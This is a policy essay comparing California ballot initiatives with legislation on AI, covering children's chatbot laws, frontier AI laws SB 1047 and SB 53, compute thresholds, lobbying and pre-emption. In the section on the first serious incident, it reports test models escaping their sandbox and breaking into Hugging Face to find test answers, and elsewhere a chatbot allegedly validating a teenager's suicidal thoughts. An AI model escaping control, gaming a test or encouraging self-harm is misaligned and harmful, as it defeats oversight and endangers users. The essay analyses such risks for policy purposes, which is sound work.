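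Other explanations are just as plausible. The governor opposed the tax, arguing that billionaires would leave. An analysis by Christopher (2026), *5 tax measures are on the California ballot*, found that Californian voters tend to reject new taxes, and the columnist Walters (2026) attributed the tax's defeat to that tradition in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*. But aversion to tax can't fully explain the defeat, because the same voters made an existing income tax on people earning over $360,000 permanent, with nearly 59 percent in favour in the count given by Echelman (2026) in *What we know about results in all 14 California ballot propositions*. They also rejected a measure to make local taxes harder to pass, as CBS News reported in *Proposition 43 rejected by California voters, AP projects*.

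Proposition 42 deserves more attention than the tax it answered. Like Proposition 22, it let people with a large financial stake limit what legislators can do later, here by banning new taxes on assets such as business holdings. Billionaires supplied most of the $159 million behind it, according to Yu and colleagues, while the advertisements, whose sponsors included firefighters' and police unions, presented it as protection for pensions. Opponents called it a "billionaire-funded trick" in the California Secretary of State's official voter guide. If Proposition 42 holds, it is a second case in which a measure won with very large spending in its favour. That would still be only a correlation, since protecting retirement savings is popular however much a campaign spends.

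### Are legislatures any better?

Defenders of the initiative reply that companies lobby legislatures too, including over AI bills, and that a popular vote at least happens in the open. This is a good argument as far as disclosure goes. California requires any ballot measure committee that raises $1 million to report its ten largest donors, and one of the committees for Proposition 45 had the utility PG&E's name in its title. Anyone could look up what Uber paid for Proposition 22. By contrast, nothing in the letterhead of the legislators' letter to the privacy agency showed that the Chamber of Commerce had a part in it.

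Only the vote is open, though. Uber, Lyft and DoorDash first used their $90 million as a threat in private talks with legislators, and the public voted because those talks failed. When such talks succeed, as in Uber's 2026 deal with the trial lawyers, there is no vote.

Legislators can repeal a law that lobbyists won from them, and voters can replace the legislators. But to undo Proposition 22 and make drivers employees, legislators would have to send the question back to the voters, or unions would have to pay for a signature drive. Either way, they would face the companies that spent $205 million to pass the measure.

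## The children's chatbot initiatives in California, 2025 to 2026

Uber and its allies went to the voters after legislators turned them down. In October 2025 a children's advocacy group did the same after a governor's veto, this time to regulate an industry. It wanted rules for companion chatbots, which are AI systems built to simulate a relationship through personal, ongoing conversations. Companies market some, such as Replika, as friends or romantic partners, but California's legal definition can also cover general assistants like ChatGPT.

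Roughly half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Several families have sued their makers. The best-known case concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from turning to his family.

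### A veto and two initiatives

By the autumn of 2025 the legislature had passed two bills on children and chatbots. Assembly Bill 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit interactions. The Senate had narrowed the bill to the most harmful behaviour to reduce opposition (California Legislature, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025), but lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies still fought it.

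Senate Bill 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, was less demanding. It requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to make clear that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might be misled. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

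On 13 October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243 and, hours later, vetoed a stricter bill. He wrote that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using chatbots, and promised to work with legislators on another bill the following year.

Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for parents, was the group behind the vetoed bill. It first said it would strengthen the bill and return to the legislature in 2026, according to its *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation*. On 22 October it also filed an initiative, the California Kids AI Safety Act, which reused much of the vetoed bill and added a good deal more, including a ban on phones during lessons and four tiers of risk for AI products that children use. The campaign started with $1 million from "concerned citizens", according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves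 to the Ballot Box*.

OpenAI responded on 5 December, when Thomas Hiltachk submitted a rival text, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act*. It largely restated Senate Bill 243, which was about to take effect. California's rule on conflicting measures helps explain why OpenAI would pay to enact a law that already existed. Both texts provided that the one with more yes votes would win, CalMatters reported. If 60 percent of voters had approved Common Sense Media's stricter measure and 62 percent had approved OpenAI's, the stricter one would have been void despite its clear majority, and many of the voters whose support for OpenAI's measure defeated it would have wanted both.

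Critics called the filing manipulative. The most likely motive was to block the other measure, but OpenAI's text would also have prevented legislators from changing the existing rules by a simple majority.

### The merger

On 9 January 2026 the two sponsors announced that they had combined their proposals in the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It was by then too late to amend Common Sense Media's text, so the merged version was submitted as an amendment to OpenAI's filing. Hiltachk signed the letter as proponent, according to Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author of the text, but the person who had filed OpenAI's version held the legal power to withdraw the measure.

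Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, said competing measures would only confuse voters. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company wanted a partner with credibility among parents and lawmakers. The Gentle Light reposted a report that OpenAI would put at least $10 million into the campaign. At 2024 prices, that would have covered little more than the signatures.

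Common Sense Media got much more than OpenAI had first offered, including age estimation, independent audits, a ban on advertising targeted at children and limits on emotional manipulation. Some of the concessions added little to what OpenAI had already announced. In September 2025, after the Raine lawsuit, the company said that parents could link their accounts to their teenagers', switch off features such as memory, and get an alert when the system detected acute distress, all of which the merged measure would have required.

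In return, Common Sense Media gave up the phone ban, the risk tiers, a new right for families to sue and its ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. It also accepted OpenAI's two-thirds amendment rule instead of its own simple-majority rule.

### The critics and the halt

Other child-safety groups learned of the deal after it was done. John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates who had lobbied alongside Common Sense Media, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Bennett was also puzzled by the tactics, because campaigners who want to bargain with a legislature normally file something stronger than they expect to get.

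On 4 February Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), representing eight advocacy groups, sent four committee chairs a clause-by-clause critique. They complained mainly that the measure defined harm too narrowly, protected companies from lawsuits and would be hard to change. They asked legislators to scrutinise it and hoped it would "inform more thorough proposals" in the same session.

Common Sense Media replied that the measure would be stronger than any other American law on children and AI, whether voters or legislators passed it, but didn't answer the objections individually. Steyer argued for using any available political tool to get most of what children need. That was an understandable position for someone whose bill the governor had just vetoed. It is a reason to accept a compromise with OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why the other groups had no part in negotiating it.

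The attorney general issued the official title and summary on 10 February, which allowed the sponsors to start collecting signatures. According to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*, campaigns that wanted their signatures checked by random sample had been advised to submit them by 17 April, which left the sponsors about nine weeks. They put the campaign on hold in February. The Assembly committee's account mentions the halt directly after the criticism, but the short time for collecting signatures may have mattered as much.

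### The law that followed

Padilla introduced Senate Bill 1119 on 17 February. In late March Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, all committee chairs, presented it with a matching Assembly bill. Common Sense Media backed the legislation in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), and several of the groups that had attacked the initiative also supported the new bill. The business lobby, led by the state Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The committee's July list of supporters and opponents does not include OpenAI.

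Legislators amended the bill five times between March and the end of August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). The Senate passed it 39 to 0, and the Assembly then passed it 64 to 4 on 31 August. Its authors called it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it on 10 September along with other bills on children and technology, 13 in total, according to LAist's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026).

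Another law in the package bans addictive feeds for under-16s, and a third exposes large social media companies to penalties of up to $1 million per child if their negligence harms children, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). Common Sense Media's first initiative had also proposed damages of up to $1 million per child against both social media and AI companies, but this proposal was dropped in the merger.

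### The texts compared

The table omits OpenAI's first text, which mostly repeated Senate Bill 243 and added the two-thirds rule.

| | Senate Bill 243 (2025) | Common Sense Media's initiative (October 2025) | Merged initiative (January 2026) | Senate Bill 1119 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Disclosure and break reminders | Ban on offering children chatbots capable of listed harms | Reasonable measures against listed outputs | Reasonable measures against a broader list |
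| Audits | None | Independent, with summaries in a public database | Independent and annual; all reports go to the attorney general | Independent; attorney general can get a report for cause |
| Families' right to sue | Yes: actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Yes: triple damages, or $5,000 per violation up to $1 million per child | Not for the new duties | Yes, for some violations |
| State penalties | None | $25,000 per violation | Up to $1,000, or $10,000 if wilful | June draft: up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional |
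| Later changes | Simple majority | Simple majority | Two-thirds, and only to further its purpose | Simple majority |

To apply any of these laws, a company must first know which users are children. Senate Bill 243's extra protections apply only to users whom the company knows to be minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out. The merged initiative would have required companies either to estimate every user's age range, applying protective settings when they couldn't, or to rely on an age signal from the user's phone or computer. The new law makes that signal mandatory. The signal comes from a 2025 statute that, from 2027, lets parents set a child's age bracket on a device and has the operating system pass it to apps. Bennett and colleagues correctly objected that the initiative made this system optional, but estimation could also have identified children whose parents never set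 up the device.

The merged text's protections against manipulation were weaker than its sponsors' publicity suggested. The sponsors announced that it would stop chatbots simulating romantic relationships with children. The clause required reasonable measures against statements that would lead a child to believe they were talking to a human, and listed romantic role-play as one example. It covered role-play only if it involved sexually explicit content, told the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interfered with real relationships. A company could have argued that the clause did not apply to romantic role-play with a child who knew the chatbot was a machine. According to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the enacted law makes companies liable for failing to take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive flattery, and outputs that foster reliance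 or isolate children from family and friends.

The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering children any chatbot foreseeably capable of doing such things. The new law lets companies offer the chatbot but requires them to take precautions, which answers the objection in Newsom's veto message.

The critics' strongest objection was to the definition of harm. The merged initiative counted only "significant physical injury" as "severe harm", and only if it resulted from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Its risk assessments and most of its safeguards depended on that definition. If months of conversation with a chatbot left a 13-year-old depressed and friendless but physically unhurt, the company would have had no "child safety risk" to assess. The measure did separately require reasonable steps against content that encourages eating disorders, so the definition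 limited less of it than the critics suggested.

The June draft of Senate Bill 1119 used a broader term, "covered harm", which included severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child, as well as financial harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. The Chamber's coalition replied that children differ too much in age and resilience for a company to apply the psychological standard. This is a real difficulty, but courts also apply "reasonable person" standards to people who differ a good deal.

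The merger also weakened the right to sue more than any other protection. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties. Families would have kept Senate Bill 243's right to sue over the old ones, and could have sued under other state laws. But the clause preserving those other suits mentioned only people acting individually "and not as a class representative or member of a class". Bennett and colleagues read this as a ban on class actions over harm to children from AI. The clause doesn't say so outright, but a company's lawyers would have argued that it did.

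The merged initiative cut penalties just as steeply. For 1,000 ordinary violations, the state could have sought $25 million under Common Sense Media's original initiative, but at most $1 million under the merged one.

The enacted law restored families' right to sue over the new protections, but only for failures involving crisis referrals, notice to parents, default settings and harmful outputs. The June draft also allowed punitive damages. Business groups objected, and successive versions of the bill published by CalMatters (2026) show that its official digest no longer included punitive damages by the time it passed. On 17 August legislators added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of covered harm to minors, but they removed it on 28 August.

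The merged initiative would have required more disclosure of audits than the new law does. Companies would have had to send every audit report to the attorney general, who would have published summaries and an annual account of common failings. Critics complained that the full reports would be confidential, but they are confidential under the new law too, and the attorney general gets one only by asking for it with cause. A separate law signed the day before creates a registry of AI auditors who must be financially independent of the companies they audit, which may make the reports more reliable but won't make them public.

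Some of the critics' other claims were weak. They suggested that an exemption for commercial systems might cover ChatGPT, but it applied only to systems used only by businesses. They also said that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, would probably escape the privacy clauses, although California and Delaware had already agreed to let the company restructure.

### The two-thirds rule

If the merged initiative had passed, legislators could have amended it only by a two-thirds vote in each house, with the governor's signature, and only in ways "consistent with and further[ing]" its purposes. Bennett and colleagues argued that this would restrict legislators while the technology advanced quickly. Padilla made a similar objection but thought the measure would amend the state constitution. The California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots*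 (2026) shows that the measure was an ordinary statute, so it would have been easier to change than Padilla feared.

Senate Bill 1119 received 64 votes in the Assembly and 39 in the Senate, more than the two-thirds thresholds of 54 and 27. Those margins do not defeat the objection, because members voted on a text that opponents had already helped to soften. To block a bill, an industry must keep 40 Assembly members from voting yes under a simple-majority rule, but only 27 under a two-thirds rule. Companies that knew this would have asked for more concessions before letting the bill through.

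Defenders of a high threshold can point out that it also protects a law from being weakened. Lobbyists in Sacramento keep working after most campaigns end, and the duty of care lasted only eleven days in August. Companies also have a legitimate interest in rules that stay the same long enough to comply with. TechNet, an industry group, complained that legislators were rewriting Senate Bill 243 before some of its requirements had taken effect.

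But the purpose clause already guards against weakening amendments, and Proposition 24 relies on such a clause without a two-thirds rule. A two-thirds threshold adds some protection in case courts read the clause loosely, but it mainly makes the measure harder to strengthen. The merged measure's purposes also included encouraging innovation and supporting economic growth, so a company could have challenged even an amendment passed by two-thirds for failing to further them.

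The speed of events supports the critics. Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026, and by the end of August legislators had voted to replace its section on minors with a much more detailed one. If voters had enacted the same section through OpenAI's first initiative, replacing it would have required a two-thirds vote in each house and might then have led to a court challenge.

### How much the threat of a vote mattered

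The legislature needed little persuading. In 2025 it had passed a stricter bill than Senate Bill 1119, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. If the threat of a ballot vote changed the outcome, it probably persuaded the governor or made companies more willing to accept a bill.

The initiative clearly influenced the text. The Assembly committee wrote that the new bills sought to build on the framework the initiative had proposed. Bauer-Kahan chaired that committee and had co-written the legislation, so the committee had little reason to credit OpenAI and Common Sense Media unless their initiative had shaped the bills. The merged initiative listed five things that a risk assessment must consider, including known vulnerabilities of children and data from actual use. The committee's summary of the June bill lists the same five in the same order, with "covered harm" in place of "severe harm".

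It is much more doubtful that the initiative caused a law to pass at all. Newsom promised a new bill nine days before Common Sense Media filed anything. Legislators were also already working on another Padilla bill, to extend Senate Bill 243, and the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it while the initiative was still active. By the time the Assembly voted, the initiative was no longer a threat, because the deadline for qualifying a measure for the November ballot had passed on 25 June. In the 2018 privacy bargain, by contrast, the initiative had qualified, and legislators passed their bill just before the deadline for withdrawing the initiative.

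Lawsuits and publicity could explain the law without an initiative. Attorney General Rob Bonta was already pressing OpenAI's chief executive about children's safety in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots that groomed children or supported suicide. The committee's analysis includes several pages on deaths and attacks that families and investigators have linked to chatbots. Weeks before the signing, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it had designed features to addict children. The settlement came too late to affect most of the drafting but may have made it easier for Newsom to sign.

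New York is a useful comparison because it has no statewide citizen initiative. Its legislature also passed a chatbot bill in 2026, building on the language of California's vetoed one. New York's legislators had read about the same deaths and lawsuits, but they faced no threat of a ballot measure. A single state is weak evidence, though, and the campaign in California may have influenced legislators elsewhere. A comparison of all the states that considered such bills, with and without the initiative process, would be more persuasive, especially if it accounted for how strict the resulting laws were.

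On the evidence so far, the initiative probably gave legislators a better first draft and had much less to do with their decision to legislate. Documents from California could settle more. Drafts that legislators circulated between the veto and 9 January would show whether they had planned audits and risk assessments before the merged text appeared. Correspondence between the sponsors and the governor's office would show whether the sponsors suspended the campaign in return for a promise, and on what terms. It would also help to know whether companies that opposed the 2025 bill softened their position while the initiative was live and hardened it again after February.

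## How California's legislature wrote its frontier AI law

California's chatbot law borrowed from a text that its sponsors had written for the ballot. The legislature alone produced the state's law on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, after one failed attempt. Companies and their trade associations worked on that bill for two years, so it is a fair test of whether legislators resist capture better than voters do.

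### Senate Bill 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill targeted models more advanced than any then known.

The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor. A new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model by regulation. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for repeat offences.

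OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made many of them in August. The main change allowed the attorney general to seek penalties only if a model had caused harm or was about to. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, which was unusual for a state bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

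Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. The first point has held up well. The second is weaker, since a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous wherever the developer deploys it. Newsom also wanted rules that kept pace with the technology, and the bill had given that task to its board.

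### The working group

After vetoing Senate Bill 1047, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had written publicly against the bill. Newsom thus chose the experts who advised on its replacement, much as the authority that commissions a citizens' assembly can choose its witnesses.

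The group reported in June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It recommended that developers disclose their risks and safety practices and report serious incidents, and that whistleblowers be protected even when the danger they report breaks no law. It also favoured independent evaluation. On scope, it warned against relying on any single threshold and wanted policymakers to be able to change the metric as well as the number.

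Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, according to the author notes in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on carrying out the law. One of that report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. States and companies are hiring from the same small pool of people, though neither move is evidence that the advice was slanted.

### What Senate Bill 53 requires

Wiener's second bill began as a measure on whistleblowers and public computing, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in that form. In July 2025 Wiener added disclosure rules based on the working group's advice, announcing them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence of support for the law's central provisions. Newsom signed the bill a year to the day after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

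The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication). Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). It doesn't mention the computing used to generate training data with another model.

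Most of the law's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts such as each new model's release date, languages and intended uses.

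The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

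Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

The law sets no safety standard. Each company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own framework, so a company can lower its risk of a penalty by promising less. Anthropic, which backed the bill, argued that it would make existing voluntary practices binding and remove the temptation to drop them under competitive pressure. That is a benefit as long as the frameworks stay demanding.

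### What the companies got removed

The bill that the Assembly committee approved 10 to 0 in July 2025 was stronger than the one Newsom signed. Amendments on 5 September weakened it. Six days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the cuts in its analysis and said they were meant to address opponents' concerns.

| | Senate Bill 1047 | Senate Bill 53, summer 2025 | Senate Bill 53, enacted |
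|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Models over 10^26 operations and $100m to train | Over 10^26 operations and $100m revenue | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500m revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if risk is unreasonable | Publish reasons for release | Publish summaries of assessments |
| Outside audits | Required | Annual from 2030 | None |
| Shutdown | Must be possible | Disclose whether it is possible | No provision |
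| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10m | $1m per violation |
| Updating the definitions | State board, by regulation | Attorney general, by regulation | Department of Technology advises; legislators decide |

For a company just over the revenue line, the highest penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue per violation.

The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which now cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. The new provisions don't protect an outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw. Other employees can still rely on an older law, but it protects people who report violations of law, and the working group had wanted to protect reports of dangers that break no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes these limits harshly,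 and it's hard to disagree.

Some of the cuts, such as dropping the audit requirement, are easier to defend. Hardly any firms could audit a frontier developer in 2025, although the 2030 start date already allowed for that.

Not all of the opponents' arguments were self-serving. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the revenue test would miss small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek. The working group had given the same warning about thresholds based on company size, though a business lobby that asks for wider regulation may be trying to make a bill harder to pass. The chamber and its allies also asked for 60 days to fix violations before any penalty, but didn't get them.

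The Assembly had the final text for about a week before passing the bill 45 to 7. But its members also had a 29-page staff analysis that explained the risks, compared the bill with New York's and printed the arguments on each side. Proposition 24's voters got far less information about automated decisions from their official material.

### The first serious incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Around 700 AI agents joined the attack, Mission Local reported.

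A deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach, which OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, "did not meet the threshold" for a report under Senate Bill 53. The Institute for Law & AI found it less clear whether the breach triggered the reporting duties in California's law or in similar laws in New York and Illinois.

The wording explains the official's answer. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, the July 2025 version also counted a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property".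 A break-in that cost Hugging Face money to investigate and repair would probably have qualified. So the September cut that removed this clause may well have decided whether the state had a right to be told about the first major incident after the law took effect.

Wiener now thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, and Newsom has moved a long way towards it. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the governor ordered agencies to draw up new safety plans, reviving parts of the vetoed bill. The state published its recommendations on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include safety standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders, and a power to cap the use of AI to design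 its successors. In August, OpenAI had also asked California for a tougher law. A company that can afford compliance may gain from rules that burden its rivals, but OpenAI had also just had an embarrassing demonstration of the risk.

The recommendations have no legal force until legislators enact them, which they can do by an ordinary majority. This is a large advantage of the legislative route. The veto and the cuts set California back two years, but nothing in the law itself stops legislators from reversing them.

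### When the threshold goes stale

In 2024, every known model was below the threshold of 10^26 operations. In late 2026, some of the best models were still below it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply there noted that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold.

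Models have fallen below the threshold because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 10^26 in 2026 and about 3.3 × 10^25 in 2027. The 2027 model would be well under the threshold but just as dangerous.

A Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations wouldn't be a "frontier model" under Senate Bill 53. If Anthropic had trained even one model above the law's threshold, it would still be a frontier developer and need a published framework. But the framework would only have to cover models above the threshold. Anthropic could release the smaller model without a transparency report, and the law would encourage but not require it to tell the state about an incident involving that model. Outsiders would struggle to check whether a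 model was below the threshold, because public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high, according to Kaplan.

Current law requires the Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. To make a change, legislators must then pass a bill and the governor must sign it. An ordinary bill signed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, more than a year after Kaplan's disclosure, and companies could lobby against it at every stage.

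The European Union's AI Act delegates more of this work. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so the imaginary Claude model would already be covered. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold based on other evidence, such as its capabilities and number of users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. The Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's attorney general would have had a similar power from 2027 under the summer version of Senate Bill 53. Delegation is faster, but it moves the lobbying to the regulator, as happened at California's privacy agency.

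If voters had passed the definition, how it could be changed would depend on the amendment rule. With no amendment clause, a new threshold would have to wait for a statewide vote, and the next regular one is in 2028. Under the two-thirds rule in OpenAI's chatbot proposal, a change would need 54 votes in the Assembly, where Senate Bill 53 got 45. More members might have voted for the bill if it had needed them, but many evidently preferred not to vote on it. Voters could also create an agency to keep the definition current, as they did for privacy rules in 2020. A separate citizen proposal would have asked them to set up a commission for frontier AI.

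One advantage of rigid rules is that they are harder to weaken. If voters had enacted the summer version of Senate Bill 53 with a clause against weakening it, the legislature couldn't have dropped the audits or the attorney general's power in September. Voters could best combine rigidity with flexibility by fixing the duties in the law and letting a regulator set the number.

Choosing a better measure is harder than lowering the number. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan replied that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Any regulator would have to settle this argument using data that the companies hold.

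### Lobbying and campaign money

Three advocacy groups sponsored Senate Bill 53: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic, unions, and dozens of AI safety and children's groups supported it. The opposition came mostly from trade associations, so individual companies didn't have to oppose the bill under their own names. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to the opponents' lobbying. The committee's account supports this but doesn't record which group asked for which cut.

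Companies also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta put $20 million into a committee for California's state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums predate most of the 2026 campaign, so they understate the final totals.

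Leading the Future and Meta's committee both launched in late August 2025, days before the September amendments. The timing doesn't prove that they caused the amendments, because trade associations had been asking for changes since at least July. But election spending can affect a bill even if none of it goes to advertisements about that bill. Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored that state's frontier AI bill, and other legislators presumably noticed.

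### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can displace, or pre-empt, a state law, whether legislators or voters passed it. Senate Bill 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule. It also overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a town can't use a local ballot measure to set its own.

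President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over such laws and the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some broadband grants. A president can't repeal a state law by order. Overriding one takes an act of Congress, a regulation under powers granted by Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the constitution. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against each federal attempt since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

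Congress has come closer to a bargain than the White House has. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In exchange, the leading developers would face audits twice a year, which California had just declined to require. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft ran to 269 pages and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. If the audits were rigorous, the trade could be worth making for anyone mainly worried about catastrophic risk, but it would be bad for people who rely on state consumer protections.

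As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general AI law and Senate Bill 53 remains in force. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, but thinks it could lead to a federal standard. If that standard pre-empts state law, California's legislators and voters will lose their power to update the threshold.

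## The proposal to create a frontier AI commission by popular vote

In December 2025 Alexander Oldham, a private citizen, proposed a California regulator that could decide which AI models the law should cover and revise that decision as the technology changed. Oldham, who had worked for his family's boat chartering business and had never run a political campaign, filed the measure as number 25-0034. He told Politico that he wrote it without lawyers or consultants and got help on the legal points from chatbots, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026).

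The state cleared the measure for signature gathering on 4 February 2026, and Oldham withdrew it three weeks later. It never went to a vote, but its 28 pages are good evidence of what someone can draft without lawyers.

Oldham amended his proposal on 5 January. The original text would have given a new commission the power to issue "capability licenses", according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. The amended version replaced the licences with advance notice and short delays.

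### Which companies it covered

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026) covered a company only if it did substantial frontier research in California, was large, and controlled a model above a "Frontier Capability Threshold". To count as large, a company had to meet two of six conditions: a valuation over $10 billion, $1 billion raised for AI, $500 million a year in AI research spending, $500 million a year in AI revenue, 500 AI staff, or a training run above 10^26 operations.

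Computing power was only one of six conditions, so a company couldn't have avoided being counted as large by training more efficiently. According to Jared Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations, but the company would still have counted as large because of its valuation and revenue.

The commission would have set the capability threshold by regulation, based on what models can do as well as how much computing they use. It would have had to review the threshold every year, and within 90 days if models moved well beyond it. Four commissioners could have started an emergency revision that took effect on publication and lasted 180 days. Oldham's draft was better on this point than Senate Bill 53, under which each change needs a new bill.

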